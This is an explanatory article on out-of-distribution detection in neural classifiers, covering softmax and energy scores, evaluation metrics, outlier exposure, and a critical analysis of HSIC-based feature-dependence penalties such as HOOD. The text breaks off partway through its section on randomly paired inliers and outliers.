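# Feature-dependence penalties for out-of-distribution detection in neural classifiers

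## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with the help of example outliers

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier learned to tell apart. A network trained on photographs of apple leaves will assign any picture, even one of a parked car, to one of its leaf classes, so users need a warning when the picture isn't of a leaf. One family of methods addresses this by including example outliers in training, which are unlabelled inputs from outside the network's classes.

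Feature-dependence penalties add a term to the training loss that pushes the vectors a network computes for familiar inputs toward statistical independence from those it computes for the example outliers. This is meant to make other kinds of unfamiliar inputs stand out too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Optimization* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach with a method called HOOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Conditional Kernel Independence Model* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2022), by an overlapping team, added a class-by-class version called Conditional-i.

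### How a classifier arrives at a confident answer

Most of a neural classifier is a feature extractor $f$, which turns an input $x$ into a vector $z = f(x)$ of a few hundred numbers (512 or 640 in the image networks that Wang and colleagues use). This vector is the feature. The final layer holds one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$ and computes a logit $s_c = w_c^\top z$, a raw measure of how well the feature matches that class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

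$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The classifier's class probabilities sum to one for any input, with no entry for "none of the above". Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, an evaluation of detection methods on apple-leaf photographs, treats this as the structural cause of overconfidence because the normalisation forces all the probability onto known classes.

A network could in principle spread the probability evenly over its classes when none fits, but the exponential in the softmax makes this unlikely. As Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, it turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because the loss rewards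 a high probability for the right class on inputs that have one and has no term for other inputs.

### Two meanings of "outlier"

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ and compares it with a threshold. In the usual form, described by Li and Zhang (2025) in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, an input counts as an outlier if $S(x) \le \beta$, with $\beta$ low enough that a large share of familiar inputs, say 95%, pass. The main task is to find a good score, and which scores are good depends on what counts as an outlier. The literature contains two definitions, which pick out different sets of inputs.

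HOOD and Conditional-i both define an outlier as an input whose true class lies outside the label set. According to Lin and colleagues, work on generative models instead defines it as an input from a different probability distribution than the training data, whatever its class. A photograph of a known leaf disease in thick fog is an outlier under the distribution-based definition but an inlier under the class-based one, where a detector that rejects it has made a mistake.

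Deep generative models can fail badly at the method the distribution-based definition suggests, which is to estimate the probability density of the training data and reject inputs where the density is low. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) tested a density model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, on pictures of house numbers from a set called SVHN. Given a random image from each set, the model assigned the higher density to the house number about 84% of the time. The class-based definition requires only some quantity that differs between inputs from the trained classes (inliers) and inputs from none of them (outliers), and this quantity doesn't have to be a density.

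### Two scores from the same logits

The simplest such quantity is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_c p_c$, which comes directly from the classifier's output. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat low values as a sign of an outlier. This works better than the 91% for noise would suggest, because outliers can get high probabilities and still be detectable as long as inliers get higher ones.

The softmax does throw something away, though. Suppose a three-class network computes the logits 6, 1 and 0 for one picture and 2, −3 and −4 for another. The differences between the logits are the same, so the probabilities are the same, with 99.1% for the top class both times. Yet the second picture matched every class much less well. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information, the energy:

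$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{c} e^{s_c / T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, which they recommend leaving at 1. Low energy indicates an inlier. The two imaginary pictures have energies of about −6.0 and −2.0, so energy distinguishes them where the softmax does not. In a real example from the same work, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number received top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

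At $T = 1$, the two scores are related by $\log \max_c p_c = E(x) + \max_c s_c$. Inliers tend to have lower energy and a higher largest logit, so the two terms partly cancel, which is why Liu and colleagues consider the softmax score biased. With the threshold set to accept 95% of inliers, switching from softmax to energy cut the share of outliers accepted from 51% to 33% on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and from 80% to 74% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

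The gain may not appear everywhere, because ordinary training does not determine the energy. The standard classification loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same number to all the logits of an input changes the energy but not the loss. When Shah applied both scores to one classifier on the leaf photographs, energy did about as badly as softmax, and both did worse than guessing when the outliers were pictures of flowers.

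### Three metrics, and why the positive class matters

A detector given ten inliers and two outliers might rank an outlier as most suspicious, followed by an inlier, the other outlier, and then the remaining nine inliers. This example follows Hendrycks and colleagues in treating outliers as the positive class, the one to be detected.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that flags 95% of the outliers. With two outliers, this means flagging both, which also flags one of the ten inliers, so FPR95 is 10%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier ranks as more suspicious than a random inlier. This holds for 19 of the 20 possible pairs, so AUROC is 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages the precision (the share of flagged inputs that are outliers) as the threshold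 loosens to flag more outliers. Precision is 1/1 at the first outlier and 2/3 at the second, so AUPR is 83%.

The last two rows below use the same detector but change the evaluation setup. The middle row replaces each outlier with five that have the same outlier score, and the last row returns to two outliers but counts the inliers as positive.

| Positive class | Inliers : outliers | FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR |
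|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 10 : 2 | 10% | 95% | 83% |
| Outliers | 10 : 10 | 10% | 95% | 94% |
| Inliers | 10 : 2 | 50% | 95% | 99% |

Only AUROC stays the same across the rows. FPR95 jumps in the last row because it now measures the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the inliers. AUPR changes with the ratio of inliers to outliers, and a detector that guesses gets an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives in the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues test with five inliers for every outlier, and Lin and colleagues adopt that ratio. Guessing therefore scores about 17% when the outliers are positive and 83% when the inliers are. With outliers as positives, an AUPR of 60% is far above chance.

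FPR95 and AUPR figures can't be compared between papers that treat different classes as positive. For the maximum softmax score on CIFAR-100, Hendrycks and colleagues, who count outliers as positive, report an AUROC of 73.1% and an AUPR of 30.1%. Liu and colleagues, who count inliers as positive, report 75.5% and 93.9% for the same score on somewhat different test sets. The detectors are about equally good despite the large difference in AUPR.

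### Training on example outliers

Both scores so far come from a classifier that has never met an outlier. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, changes the training. Alongside the labelled inliers, the network receives images or text from a large auxiliary collection, and the loss asks for an even spread of probability on them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{inliers}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log p_c(x')\Big]$$

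$C$ is the number of classes, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the outlier term (0.5 for images, 1.0 for text). The outlier term is smallest when every class gets probability $1/C$. Its slope with respect to the logit $s_c$ is $p_c - 1/C$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, so each training step on this term lowers the logits of classes with probability above $1/C$ and raises the logits of those below it. At test time the detector still uses the maximum softmax probability. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, training with web images as example outliers reduced the share of inliers wrongly flagged from 62.7% to 38.5%, at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers, and raised AUPR from 30.1% to 58.2%.

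Liu and colleagues turned their energy score into a training loss of the same kind. In place of the outlier term above it uses

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{inliers}}\big[\max(0, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\big]$$

which penalises inliers whose energy lies above one margin and outliers whose energy lies below another. This supplies what ordinary training lacks, a reason for the energy to settle at different levels for the two groups.

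All of these methods assume that a network that learns to tell inliers from the training outliers will also detect outliers it has never seen. Lin and colleagues state this assumption outright, but nothing guarantees that it holds. The best evidence for it in the original experiments comes from a classifier of house numbers that was trained with natural photographs as outliers and then had to flag icons and emojis. Its false alarms, again with 95% of the outliers caught, fell from 11.4% of inliers to 0.3%. But when Hendrycks and colleagues made training outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything new. Text detectors were also weaker when the raw outliers contained an easy giveaway. Transfer seems to depend on there being no simple cue that separates the training outliers from inliers but is useless for detecting other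 outliers.

The benefit of outlier exposure also depends on how closely the test outliers resemble the inliers. House numbers are far outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier because they look very different from its inliers. The standard example of near outliers is CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The two sets share no class, but CIFAR-10 has trucks and CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks. Before exposure, the CIFAR-100 classifier of Hendrycks and colleagues was, if anything, slightly better at detecting the near outliers, with an AUROC of 75.4% against 71.4% for house numbers. Exposure raised the AUROC to 86.9% for house numbers but only to 75.7% for the near outliers, whose AUPR fell slightly. Most papers report an average over several test sets, which can hide this difference.

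Outlier exposure is still the usual starting point and baseline for new methods. On leaf photographs, with flowers as the near outliers, Shah found that it raised AUROC from 41.5% to 82.6%, and that energy fine-tuning reached 95.2%. These results are much better than the near-outlier result on CIFAR, even with only 1,600 training outliers, so the failure seen on CIFAR does not always occur.

Some recent work targets near outliers directly. In *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025) blend the logits of an inlier and an outlier and train toward a target partway between the correct label and an even spread over the classes. With an added consistency term, they get AUROCs above 99% on bird and aircraft classes held out of training. *AOE* (2026) argues that an even spread erases real information about which inlier classes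 an outlier resembles, and instead uses a softened copy of the network's own prediction as the target.

A method that improves on outlier exposure by one metric can do worse by another. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes as inliers and 800 others as training outliers, *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a better FPR95 than outlier exposure (63.6% against 69.2%) but a worse AUROC (80.8% against 85.8%). All these methods also need outliers to train on, and some applications can't supply many. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of sound recordings from defective machines, which are scarce because defects are rare.

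### From predictions to features

Outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning both constrain the network's output for each outlier individually. Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its predicted probability evenly across the classes, while energy fine-tuning trains it to give the outlier a high energy. The features change only as much as needed to produce these outputs. HOOD and Conditional-i constrain the features directly. During training, they penalise the statistical dependence between a set of inlier features and a set of outlier features, which they measure with a kernel statistic called the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC).

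Lin and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that if outlier classes differ in meaning from inlier classes, an inlier's feature should reveal little about an outlier's. They add that inliers and outliers will be harder to tell apart if the network leaves their features strongly dependent. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that features representing different things should be poor predictors of each other. The inliers keep their ordinary classification loss, so their features must still identify the classes. The penalty doesn't require the network to make any particular prediction for outliers.

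## A kernel measure of dependence and the training loss built on it

HOOD adds a dependence penalty to the classification loss, so its measure of dependence must be easy to compute from a batch of features and possible to lower by gradient descent. HSIC meets both requirements. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) proposed HSIC as a statistic for testing whether two variables are independent, and Lin and colleagues use it as a loss.

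### Independence and mutual information

Two random variables $z$ and $g$ are independent if their joint distribution equals the product of their marginal distributions, $p(z, g) = p(z)\,p(g)$. Knowing the value of one then doesn't change the distribution of the other.

Suppose a network computes a single number for each input, and four inliers, each paired with an outlier, have the features (0, 0, 1, 1). If the outliers' features are also (0, 0, 1, 1), in that order, each outlier's feature matches its partner's, and the dependence is total. If the outliers' features are (0, 1, 0, 1), each of the four combinations of values occurs once, so knowing an inlier's feature doesn't help predict its partner's. The outliers have two zeros and two ones in both cases, differing only in order.

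Mutual information measures dependence by comparing the joint distribution with the product of the marginals:

$$I(z; g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z, g)}{p(z)\,p(g)}\right]$$

Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 bit for the first arrangement of outliers and 0 bits for the second. It is 1 bit in the first because the inlier's feature determines which of two equally likely possibilities holds.

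Counting combinations works for features that are 0 or 1, but not for vectors of several hundred real numbers, because no combination occurs twice. Lin and colleagues want to limit the mutual information between inlier and outlier features but consider it too hard to estimate during training. They penalise the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) instead because, with a suitable kernel, it is like mutual information in being zero exactly when the features are independent.

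### From similarities to HSIC

A kernel $k(z, z')$ gives the similarity of two feature vectors. The linear kernel is their dot product, $z^\top z'$. The Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, is

$$k(z, z') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z - z'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far apart two vectors must be before they count as dissimilar.

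Every valid kernel is a dot product in disguise. There is some mapping $\phi$ into another space, often one with infinitely many dimensions, such that $k(z, z') = \langle \phi(z), \phi(z') \rangle$. Averaging $\phi(z)$ over a whole distribution gives a single point in that space, which represents the distribution. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), as *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines it, is the distance between the points for two distributions $p$ and $q$. Nobody has to compute $\phi$ to find this distance, because its square needs only kernel values:

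$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p, q) = \big(\mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') - \mathbb{E}\,k(x, y)\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') - \mathbb{E}\,k(x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $p$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $q$. The squared MMD is large when draws from the same distribution resemble each other more than draws from different distributions do.

HSIC is the squared MMD between two distributions over pairs. One is the joint distribution $p(z, g)$, which describes the pairs as they actually occur. The other is the product $p(z)\,p(g)$, which describes the pairs that would occur if $z$ and $g$ had nothing to do with each other. This also requires a similarity between two pairs, and the usual choice, described in *An Overview of Causal Inference using Kernel Embeddings* (2024), is to multiply the similarity of the two $z$ values by the similarity of the two $g$ values. Substituting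 this product into the formula for MMD gives

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(z, g) = \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')\,k(g, g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{z,g}\big[\mathbb{E}_{z'}k(z, z')\;\mathbb{E}_{g'}k(g, g')\big] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')]\;\mathbb{E}[k(g, g')]$$

where $(z', g')$ is a second pair, drawn independently of the first. If we treat the four imaginary pairs as the whole distribution and use the linear kernel, the three terms for the matching order are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/16, so HSIC is 1/4 − 1/4 + 1/16 = 1/16. For the order (0, 1, 0, 1) it is 1/16 − 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.

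HSIC is always zero when the variables are independent, but whether a zero HSIC implies independence depends on the kernel. It does for characteristic kernels, meaning those for which no two distributions share an average point in the kernel's feature space. *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* (Gretton, 2015) proves that, for a broad class of kernels that includes the Gaussian, it is enough for the kernel on each variable to be characteristic. The linear kernel is not characteristic because it represents a distribution only by its mean.

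### Estimating HSIC from a batch

A training step has only a batch of $N$ pairs $(z_1, g_1), \dots, (z_N, g_N)$, so HOOD uses the estimator of Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K H L H)$$

All the matrices are $N \times N$. $K_{ij} = k(z_i, z_j)$ is the similarity of inliers $i$ and $j$, and $L_{ij} = k(g_i, g_j)$ is the similarity of their partners. The centring matrix is $H = I - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $I$ is the identity and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Multiplying $K$ by $H$ on both sides subtracts the mean of each row and each column and adds back the overall mean, so the rows and columns of the result, $\tilde K = HKH$, all sum to zero. The same operation turns $L$ into $\tilde L$.

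The trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, then equals $\sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij} \tilde L_{ij}$. *Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing*, by Zhang, Filippi and colleagues, describes the estimator as measuring the average similarity between the centred kernel matrices. The estimate is high if inliers that resemble each other tend to have partners that resemble each other.

For the inlier features (0, 0, 1, 1) and the linear kernel, the two matrices are

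$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde K = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Outliers with features (0, 0, 1, 1) have the same centred matrix. All 16 products are then 1/16, the trace is 1, and the estimate is 1/9. For outliers with features (0, 1, 0, 1), the centred matrix is

$$\tilde L = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 1&-1&1&-1\\-1&1&-1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\-1&1&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

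Its signs agree with those of $\tilde K$ in eight places and disagree in the other eight, so the products cancel and the estimate is 0. (The first estimate is 1/9 and not the 1/16 found above because the estimator divides by $(N-1)^2$ and not $N^2$. With 128 pairs, the difference is under 2%.)

The estimator is biased upward. A finite sample of independent variables almost always shows some chance alignment, and since the estimate can't be negative, these chance values don't average out to zero across batches. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that this bias can inflate HSIC-based comparisons between neural networks when samples are small. The bias shrinks as $N$ grows, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof that the estimate approaches the true value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$.

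Wang and colleagues, who use the same estimator in Conditional-i, think the bias matters in practice. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers, cutting the inlier batch from 256 to 16 lowered AUPR from 61.5% to 47.3% and AUROC from 90.0% to 87.4%. They attribute these drops to the smaller batch's greater bias. FPR95 barely changed (32.7% against 33.4%). But the experiment can't isolate the effect of the bias, because a smaller batch also makes the gradient of the classification loss noisier.

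### What a linear kernel measures

With a linear kernel, HSIC reduces to a familiar statistical quantity. Let $Z$ and $G$ be the $N \times d$ matrices that hold the centred inlier and outlier features as rows. Then $\tilde K = ZZ^\top$ and $\tilde L = GG^\top$, and rearranging the trace gives

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(ZZ^\top GG^\top)}{(N-1)^2} = \left\|\frac{Z^\top G}{N-1}\right\|_F^2 = \|C\|_F^2$$

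Each entry $C_{ab}$ of the cross-covariance matrix $C$ is the covariance between component $a$ of an inlier's feature and component $b$ of its partner's, and $\|C\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. If each component is standardised to variance 1, the entries are correlations. This form of the identity comes from Kornblith and colleagues. Lin and colleagues drop the factor $1/(N-1)^2$ partway through their version, which changes the scale but not the argument.

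The penalty therefore pushes the covariance for every combination of components toward zero, including combinations of different components. With 512-dimensional features, there are 262,144 such covariances. In the four-point example, $C$ is a single number, 1/3 for the matching order and 0 for the other, and its squares are 1/9 and 0, as before.

Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence. Consider four pairs spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The two numbers are dependent, since the second must be 0 whenever the first is 1 or −1, but their covariance and linear HSIC are both zero. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel ($\sigma = 1$) on each variable detects the dependence, giving an estimate of about 0.014. Gretton uses a continuous version of this circle to show that a characteristic kernel on only one variable isn't enough, because HSIC still misses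 the dependence if the other kernel is linear.

Lin and colleagues also try the linear kernel in HOOD and claim that HSIC computed with it still measures independence, but Gretton's ring is a counterexample.

### One training step

For CIFAR-100, HOOD trains on batches of 128 inliers and 256 outliers. A step goes as follows.

1. Draw 128 labelled inliers and 256 unlabelled training outliers.
2. Run all 384 images through the feature extractor.
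3. Compute the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the inliers, using their labels and the final classification layer.
4. Pair the 128 inlier features with the first 128 outlier features, build the kernel matrices $K$ and $L$, and compute $\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}$.
5. Pair the same inlier features with the remaining 128 outlier features, compute a second $\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}$, and average the two.
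6. Add the average, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the cross-entropy, and update the network by gradient descent on the sum.

The full loss, written for a single set of $N$ pairs, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \lambda\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(z, g)$$

where $y_i$ is the true class of inlier $x_i$. The pairing carries no meaning, because an inlier's partner is whichever outlier has the same position in the batch. The next section examines what the penalty can do under those conditions.

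HOOD needs only modest computation to estimate HSIC, since each of its kernel matrices has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries. It also needs no second network to estimate the dependence. Zhang and colleagues describe HSIC as computationally demanding on large datasets because the computation grows at least with the square of the number of examples.

The gradient shows what the penalty does to an individual outlier. With a linear kernel, the derivative with respect to the feature of outlier $i$ is

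$$\frac{\partial\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}}{\partial g_i} = \frac{2}{N-1}\,C^\top \tilde z_i$$

where $\tilde z_i$ is the centred feature of its partner. The vector $C^\top \tilde z_i$ points in the direction in which, going by the covariances in the batch, outliers tend to lie when their partners look like $\tilde z_i$. Gradient descent moves the outlier the opposite way. In the four-point example with matching features, this raises the two outlier features at 0 and lowers the two at 1, so the outliers move toward each other.

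The HSIC gradient also acts on the inliers, but cross-entropy opposes any change that would make the classes harder to tell apart. Outliers enter the loss only through HSIC, so cross-entropy doesn't limit how their features change in the same way. The HSIC penalty on an outlier depends on the rest of the batch, whereas in outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning an outlier's target does not.

### Does a lower penalty mean less shared information?

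Lin and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that inliers should carry little information about outliers from other classes, which is an argument for low mutual information. To show that HOOD achieves this, they report that HSIC stays lower during training under HOOD than under the other methods they compare. But HOOD is trained to minimise HSIC, so this result is expected, and it doesn't show whether mutual information is also low.

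The two measures agree at zero but can differ everywhere else. If we halve every feature in the matching four-point example, so that inliers and outliers both have the features (0, 0, ½, ½), linear HSIC falls from 1/9 to 1/144. The mutual information is still 1 bit, since each inlier's feature still determines its partner's. Kornblith and colleagues state that, in general, HSIC is not an estimator of mutual information and changes with the scale of the features.

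A network could therefore lower the penalty by making its features smaller, without making them any less dependent. Lin and colleagues' analysis of the linear case assumes standardised features, which would rule this out, but their pseudocode passes the features to HSIC as they are. Normalised versions of HSIC exist. Kornblith and colleagues use one called centred kernel alignment (CKA),

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, K)\;\mathrm{HSIC}(L, L)}}$$

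which is 1 in the matching example both before and after the halving.

HSIC can be a useful training signal even when it doesn't track mutual information. *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) uses it in the opposite direction from HOOD, training a network to increase the dependence between an image's features and its identity. This dependence is known in advance to exist because distorted copies of an image share its identity. HOOD has no comparable link between an inlier and its partner. Wang and colleagues later wrote that HOOD had shown practical value but lacked theoretical justification.

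### Settings and sensitivity

HOOD adds two settings to those of an ordinary classifier, the weight $\lambda$ and the bandwidth $\sigma$. Lin and colleagues choose them once for each combination of inliers and training outliers, and use the same values for every test set.

| Inliers | $\sigma$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 8 | 3.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (small images of 200 kinds of object) | 4 | 0.6 |

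The training commands released by Lin and colleagues use the same two values for CIFAR-100. The paper uses "kernel temperature" for $\sigma^2$ in one place and for $\sigma$ in another, so the kernel is worth checking when reimplementing the method from the paper alone. Reading the 5 as $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$ would make the bandwidth less than half as wide.

On CIFAR-100, HOOD outperformed the baselines across a wide range of penalty weights $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is very large, the penalty dominates and damages the classifier, and when it is very small, the penalty has little effect. Performance was also fairly stable as $\sigma$ varied, with the best values between 4 and 8.

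The settings $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ interact. When $\sigma$ is large compared with the distances between features, the Gaussian kernel acts nearly linearly, and HSIC is approximately its linear-kernel value divided by $\sigma^4$. In the matching four-point example with $\sigma = 5$, the Gaussian estimate is 0.000174, close to the linear value of 1/9 divided by 625, which is 0.000178. Doubling $\sigma$ in this range cuts the penalty by a factor of about 16, much as reducing $\lambda$ would.

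If $\sigma$ is instead much smaller than the distances, different features have almost no similarity, so both kernel matrices are close to the identity. The estimate then stays near $1/(N-1)$ however the features are arranged, and the penalty has almost no gradient. A good $\sigma$ therefore depends on the scale of the features, which changes during training. Kornblith and colleagues handle this by setting $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between examples, whereas HOOD keeps it fixed.

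Lin and colleagues also compared three kernels on CIFAR-100, with strong image distortions applied to the training outliers. The inverse multiquadric kernel in the last row resembles the Gaussian, but its similarity falls off more slowly with distance. Outliers are the positive class here.

| Kernel | FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (RBF) | 34.44% | 88.37% | 67.90% |
| Linear | 34.72% | 88.15% | 67.54% |
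| Inverse multiquadric | 35.13% | 88.46% | 67.33% |

The differences between kernels are negligible. With the Gaussian kernel, FPR95 had a standard deviation of 1.12 points between training runs, larger than the FPR95 gap between any two kernels. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that HOOD is robust to the choice of kernel.

It also suggests that the benefit doesn't come from statistical independence. The linear kernel penalises only covariance, yet it does as well as two kernels that can detect every kind of dependence. Removing the covariance may be enough, or $\sigma = 5$ may be so wide compared with the distances between the features that the Gaussian kernel acted as a linear one. Lin and colleagues don't report those distances, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the evidence gives no reason to think that removing nonlinear dependence improves detection.

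### Dependence and distance

HSIC is itself an MMD, but Lin and colleagues argue that measuring the MMD directly between the inlier and outlier features, which seems simpler, would be a different objective. Two features can have distributions that are far apart without being independent. In their example, the two features are related by $z = 10000 - 3g$. If $g$ lies between 0 and 1, $z$ lies between 9,997 and 10,000, yet each variable determines the other completely.

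The four-point example shows all the combinations. The inliers again have features (0, 0, 1, 1). Both measures use a linear kernel, so the squared MMD is the squared difference between the means.

| Outlier features | Squared MMD from inliers | HSIC with inliers |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1/9 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 10, 11, 11) | 100 | 1/9 |
| (10, 11, 10, 11) | 100 | 0 |

Adding 10 to every outlier feature changes the MMD but not HSIC, and reordering the outliers changes HSIC but not the MMD.

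For detection, though, the example weakens the case for independence. A detector receives one input at a time, with no paired input to compare it with. It can separate the outliers in the last two rows perfectly with a threshold at 5, even though those in the third row are fully dependent on the inliers. The outliers in the second row are independent of the inliers, but no function of the feature can identify them, because both groups have the same values. The features in Lin and colleagues' example, $z = 10000 - 3g$, would also be trivial to tell apart.

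So independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for detection. If HOOD separates inliers from outliers, some other effect of combining the penalty with the classification loss must cause the separation.

Lin and colleagues tested the direct alternative, a baseline whose loss uses the MMD between inlier and outlier features. The table gives FPR95 averaged over several test sets, again with outliers as the positive class. The first results column is for an ordinary classifier that uses the maximum softmax probability, and the HOOD results are for the version without strong distortions of the outliers.

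| Inliers | No training outliers | MMD baseline | HOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 65.84% | 61.38% | 43.81% |
| Places365 | 84.81% | 86.02% | 53.85% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 62.83% | 0.77% | 0.01% |

They conclude that pushing the training outliers into a separate region teaches the network little that carries over to new outliers. The first two rows fit this conclusion, since the baseline gains less than five points on CIFAR-100 and does slightly worse than the ordinary classifier on Places365. But on Tiny-ImageNet the baseline wrongly flags fewer than 1% of inliers, compared with 7.77% for outlier exposure in the same experiments, so separation by distance evidently does sometimes transfer to new outliers.

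It's also unclear how good a version of the MMD method Lin and colleagues tested. Forcing the two groups apart requires maximising the MMD, but in their analysis they write of minimising it, which would pull the groups together, as in methods that adapt a classifier to a new kind of data. The near-perfect result on Tiny-ImageNet suggests that the baseline did push the groups apart. But they give neither the weight of the MMD term nor the test score they used with it, while HOOD's results rely on a score designed for HOOD.

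Maximising the MMD with a Gaussian kernel encourages inliers to be similar to each other regardless of class, because the formula includes the term $\mathbb{E}[k(z, z')]$. This works against the classifier. A distance penalty without that term might do better, so the baseline's weak results on CIFAR-100 and Places365 are not strong evidence that penalising dependence is better than penalising distance.

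## What the penalty does when inliers and outliers are paired at random

HSIC measures dependence between paired observations, so the pairs need some reason to belong together. *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2007) builds a significance test on HSIC and applies it to, among other examples, Canadian parliamentary text in which each English passage has a French translation. Shuffling the French passages would destroy the dependence, even though both collections would still contain the same text.

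HOOD's inliers and outliers come from separate collections, and no outlier corresponds to a particular inlier. Each inlier is paired with two outliers per epoch, usually different ones each time. Lin and colleagues fix in advance which outliers each epoch uses, so that all the methods they compare see the same ones, but this doesn't fix which inlier each outlier is paired with. The penalty therefore can't work by removing dependence between inlier and outlier features, because this sampling procedure creates none.

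### Independent draws have independent features

Let $x$ be a random inlier and $a$ a random outlier, drawn separately. Knowing $x$ says nothing about $a$. A network with fixed weights computes $z = f(x)$ from $x$ alone and $g = f(a)$ from $a$ alone, so knowing $z$ says nothing about $g$ either:

$$p(z, g) = p(z)\,p(g) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{HSIC}(z, g) = 0 \ \text{ for any weights}$$

This is true of both untrained networks and networks trained with HOOD. Since the true HSIC is zero for all weights, its gradient is also zero, and it can't train the network. The true mutual information is also zero here, so it couldn't train the network either.

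Lin and colleagues describe the paired samples as jointly observed by the network, and in a sense the shared weights do link them. Across many networks with different weights, $z$ and $g$ would be dependent, since $z$ would give a hint about which network produced it and therefore about $g$. But the HSIC estimate can't detect this dependence, because every pair in a batch passes through the same network.

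Batch normalisation slightly complicates the argument because it rescales features using statistics from the whole batch, so the inliers in a batch can affect the outliers' features. But these statistics don't depend on the pairing, so an outlier's feature contains no more information about its partner than about any other inlier in the batch.

The order of the outliers doesn't create dependence either. According to Wang and colleagues, HOOD reads its outliers in consecutive blocks from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, where an image's position is related to its category. Outliers in the same batch may therefore resemble each other, but as long as the inliers are in random order, no outlier resembles the inlier it is paired with more than expected by chance.

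One possible exception is when HOOD runs without real outliers and uses heavily distorted inliers instead. If a distorted image is paired with the image it came from, their features will be dependent.

### The estimate for unrelated pairs

The loss uses an estimate of HSIC, and this estimate is almost never exactly zero. Averaging it over all the ways of pairing the $N$ inliers in a fixed batch with the $N$ outliers gives its typical size.

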